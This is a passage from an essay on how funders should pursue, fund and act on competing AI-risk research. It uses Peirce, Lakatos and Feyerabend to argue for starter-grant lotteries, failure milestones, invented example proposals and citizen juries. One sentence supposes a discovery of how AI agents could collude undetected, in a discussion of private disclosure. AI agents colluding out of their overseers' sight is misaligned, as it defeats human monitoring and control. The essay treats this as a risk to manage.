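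Peirce's economy of research limits proliferation by favoring theories that are cheap to begin testing. It limits tenacity by slowing funding once a program costs more and yields less knowledge, though Shaw wouldn't necessarily end the funding. He calls the supporting studies messy and says the model isn't reliable enough for concrete policy decisions. Agent foundations may not follow this pattern of rising costs and shrinking returns anyway, because a mathematician needs little more equipment in the tenth year than in the first.

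Several funders already use lotteries more cautiously. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among those that draw lots between proposals above a quality threshold. It objects that a clearly better proposal can then lose to a weaker one. In *Written evidence submitted by Byron Hyde (UKI0007)*, Hyde suggested to the British Parliament that funders use a lottery only to break ties between proposals that several rounds of review have found to be roughly equal in quality.

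Wang has the best evidence that reviewers' scores contain information a lottery would ignore. He studied 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected, and asked what would have happened if it had accepted a few more. When the extra places equaled 10% of the year's accepted papers, papers chosen by average score did better on later citations than papers drawn at random. Papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic did about as well as the random draw, and nearly eight percentile points worse than those chosen by average score. This result counts strongly against the view that a lone supporter usually sees what the others missed.

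Wang's result is less of a problem for a lottery among new theories. Popular topics attract more citations, and these reviewers were judging work in a field with fairly settled methods, where Shaw expects review to work. Wang also drew his lottery from all the rejected papers, while funders usually draw from proposals that have passed a first review. His result is a good reason to leave established programs to reviewers.

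A funder with $10 million could spend $6.5 million on established programs through ordinary review, $500,000 on critics of its premise, and $3 million on 30 starter grants of $100,000, awarded by lottery. No camp would hold a majority on the panel that screens proposals for the lottery. The panel could remove a proposal only by stating an error in it or an objection that the applicant had refused to answer. Each person could enter only once, because otherwise a camp could use a language model to flood the lottery with proposals.

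If 90 proposals pass screening, each has a one in three chance of being funded. The drawback is that about 30% of good applicants will still be unfunded after three rounds. Screening can also be biased, so the funder should publish the panel's reasons.

### Set the same dates and signs of failure

Every project should report after two years and again after five, and the funder should look for the same signs of failure in all of them:

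- It missed a prediction or milestone that it had set for itself, and its researchers changed nothing.
- It has left an informed critic's main objection unanswered.
- All its new results concern problems that it created itself.

These signs come mostly from Lakatos, who wanted researchers to keep a public record of their failures and distrusted programs that solve only their own puzzles. The dates come from Peirce's economy of research, which lets a funder decide at each step whether the next one is worth the money. Five years is also about as far ahead as anyone can usefully forecast. Shaw (2022), in *Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction*, reports from a rough survey of studies that scientists' forecasts of research get dramatically worse beyond that.

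Feyerabend would have objected to any deadline. He thought the case for giving a theory more time was as strong late in its life as at the start. His example was Ludwig Boltzmann, who kept defending atoms through the kinetic theory's worst years. A funder can allow for such cases with a mild penalty. If a project showed these signs, its grant would shrink to enough for one person to continue part-time, and its researchers could apply for more when they had something new.

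Camps can have the same milestone dates without progressing at the same speed. A theorist's two-year milestone can be a theorem and an auditor's can be a finished audit, as long as each chose the milestone in advance.

### Four invented proposals

Suppose the funder receives these applications:

- Two mathematicians want $200,000 to study programs like FairBot that can only estimate, without proving, what an opponent will do. They promise to identify a property of real AI agents that would make their results apply.
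- An economist wants $400,000 to follow 500 randomly chosen firms for three years. She will record how long they take to hand a task to AI once a product can do it, and predicts that most will take over two years.
- A civil rights group wants $150,000 to audit a system that a county uses to flag benefit claims as fraudulent.
- A retired engineer wants $1 million to promote a 400-page theory of consciousness, gravity and AI alignment that he wrote with a language model. He wants governments to require every AI system to satisfy its main equation.

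| Proposal | Pursuit | Funding | Policy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Yes. | One ticket for a $100,000 starter grant. | None until somebody shows that the results fit real AI agents. |
| Adoption study | Yes. | Yes, through ordinary review, if it adds AI companies to the sample. | It can help governments plan job training, but can't show that superintelligence won't arrive. |
| Audit | Yes. | Yes, through ordinary review, and soon. | The county can act on a clear result, but the audit can't justify a national ban. |
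| Grand theory | Yes, in his own time. | Not yet. He gets a ticket if he can explain and defend one claim. | None. |

The mathematicians go into the lottery because nobody can say how valuable their results would be. Their milestone is to identify, within two years, a property that someone could measure in a neural network. They can meet it without running an experiment. Proving theorems about more imaginary programs isn't enough, because that only solves problems they invented themselves.

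Reviewers can judge the economist's method because economists have used surveys like hers for decades. By surveying 500 firms, she can estimate, to within about four percentage points, the share that have adopted a tool. A member of the AI Futures Project would object, as the group did to Narayanan and Kapoor, that ordinary firms don't determine the pace of change. She can answer by following several AI companies separately.

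For the audit, suppose the group checks 1,000 honest claimants from each of two ethnic groups and finds that the system wrongly flagged 60 in one and 30 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 500 audits. The county could respond by having an employee check every flag before payments stop. This would cost little and be easy to reverse, so it needs less evidence than a ban would.

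The panel can't read 400 pages from every applicant like the engineer, but it could ask him for two pages stating one claim and a way to test it, then question him for half an hour without his language model. If he manages this, he gets the same ticket as the mathematicians. He would still have to answer questions if he had a computer-checked proof, because the proof can't show that satisfying the equation makes an AI system harmless. A professor who sent in a similar manuscript should face the same questioning.

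### Fair and unfair differences

These verdicts are unequal, which the rules permit when evidence, cost, stage or danger differs. The county may act on the audit, while nobody may act on the theorem, because the evidence is different. The economist gets four times as much money as the mathematicians could win because her study costs more and uses established methods.

A funder can detect the double standards these rules forbid by imagining the same proposal with the opposite conclusion. If the economist had predicted that most firms would adopt a tool within six months, with the same sample and budget, would reviewers still have asked her to add AI companies? If they ask only when they dislike the forecast, they are applying a double standard. The funder would also break the rules if it accepted "we need more time" only from camps it favors, counted company money against only one camp, or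 required the engineer, but not a well-known blogger, to hold a university post.

Danger can justify restrictions even on good research. In his manuscript, Feyerabend imagines a discovery that supplies the last missing part of a military program to conquer the world. He writes that a scientist that close to the "battleline" can't ignore how people will use the result. He calls it childish to reply that someone else would publish it anyway. Others might overlook part of it, he argues, and there is no reason to hurry them. If the mathematicians found a practical way for AI agents to collude undetected, the funder could ask them to show it privately to the people who run such agents before publishing. It would then have to ask the same of an auditor who found a way to steal claimants' records.

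### When there seems to be no time

People who expect a catastrophe within a few years may think that lotteries and paid critics are luxuries. Shaw's 2022 paper helps here because it defines urgent research more strictly than most applicants do. Research is urgent only if people have the staff, equipment and permission to do it, they can expect the knowledge in time, and there is a moral need for it. Shaw illustrates the condition about time with a president who demands a bomb by next Saturday that harms only foreign spies. Nobody can make it by then, so his need, however great, is no reason to fund it.

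The benefits audit could meet all three conditions if the county released its records. Agent foundations meets the moral condition if the danger is real, but it may not meet the time condition. If dangerous AI is three years away and the theory will take fifteen, urgency is a reason to fund faster work, such as experiments or computer security.

Urgency can also justify acting on weaker evidence. Some AIDS activists wanted clinical trials to include patients who had other illnesses, as most people with AIDS did. The results would be less reliable, but doctors could use them sooner. A funder may make the same trade for AI by setting earlier review dates and moving money toward projects that will finish in time, provided it does so for every camp with an urgent need, including people losing benefits this month.

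The funder shouldn't save time by dropping the critics. They cost $500,000 out of $10 million, and if the whole budget depends on one forecast, checking that forecast is among the most useful ways to spend the money. This reply is weakest when a disaster may be only weeks away. A funder who reasonably believed that would be right to suspend the lottery, but should state the conditions for restarting it.

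### Letting citizens decide

All five rules leave most decisions to researchers and funders. Feyerabend, who wanted citizens to supervise science wherever it affects them, would have disliked that. In the manuscript he notes that experts rarely agree on difficult matters, so "science knows best" soon means "our scientists know best". Courts already handle such disagreements by having the experts testify and letting a jury, mainly laypeople, decide whom to believe. He was confident ordinary people could judge experts this way if they worked at it, because good lawyers regularly learn enough to expose the weak points in an expert's testimony.

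He also thought citizens should take part "even if it should lower the success rate of the decisions", because they learn by doing it. At his most radical, he wanted all traditions to have equal access to power. Bschir (2024), in *Feyerabend’s humanitarian pluralism and its relevance for science-based policy*, finds that Feyerabend called this outlook humanitarian without explaining the word. A reader can accept juries without accepting that a family who get messages from their grandmother through a chatbot should have as much say over AI policy as anyone who has studied it.

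Brown raises a practical difficulty, which he takes from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Anyone with time and access to a library can dispute an argument, but to keep disputing a laboratory result, one eventually needs another laboratory. Similarly, a jury can question a company's account of its newest AI model but can't train a second one to check. Brown suggests that scientists, policy specialists, members of the public and people with local knowledge investigate a policy question together. Experts would keep some authority within their specialty, but the group would decide each time how far their results bear on the question.

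Citizens, rather than the camps, could decide whether to act on a result, which the rules already treat separately from research, and how to divide money between problems such as present discrimination and future catastrophe. No formula settles how to divide the money, and every camp has an interest in the answer. *Differentiating Scientific Inquiry and Politics* (2023) counts setting the amount of public funding as a fully legitimate political influence on science. A jury of 24 people chosen at random could hear each camp cross-examine the others and then set the size of each budget, but it would have no say over whether a theorem is true.

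Feyerabend wanted the affected citizens to decide, but it isn't always clear who they are. For the benefits audit, they are mostly the county's claimants. If a mistake could kill everyone, they include people in other countries and people not yet born, and no jury can represent them all. A jury might also be so impressed by the engineer that it created a budget for theories like his. A private foundation could refuse to pay, but a government that had promised to follow the jury would have to, though it could still make the engineer answer questions before he got any money.
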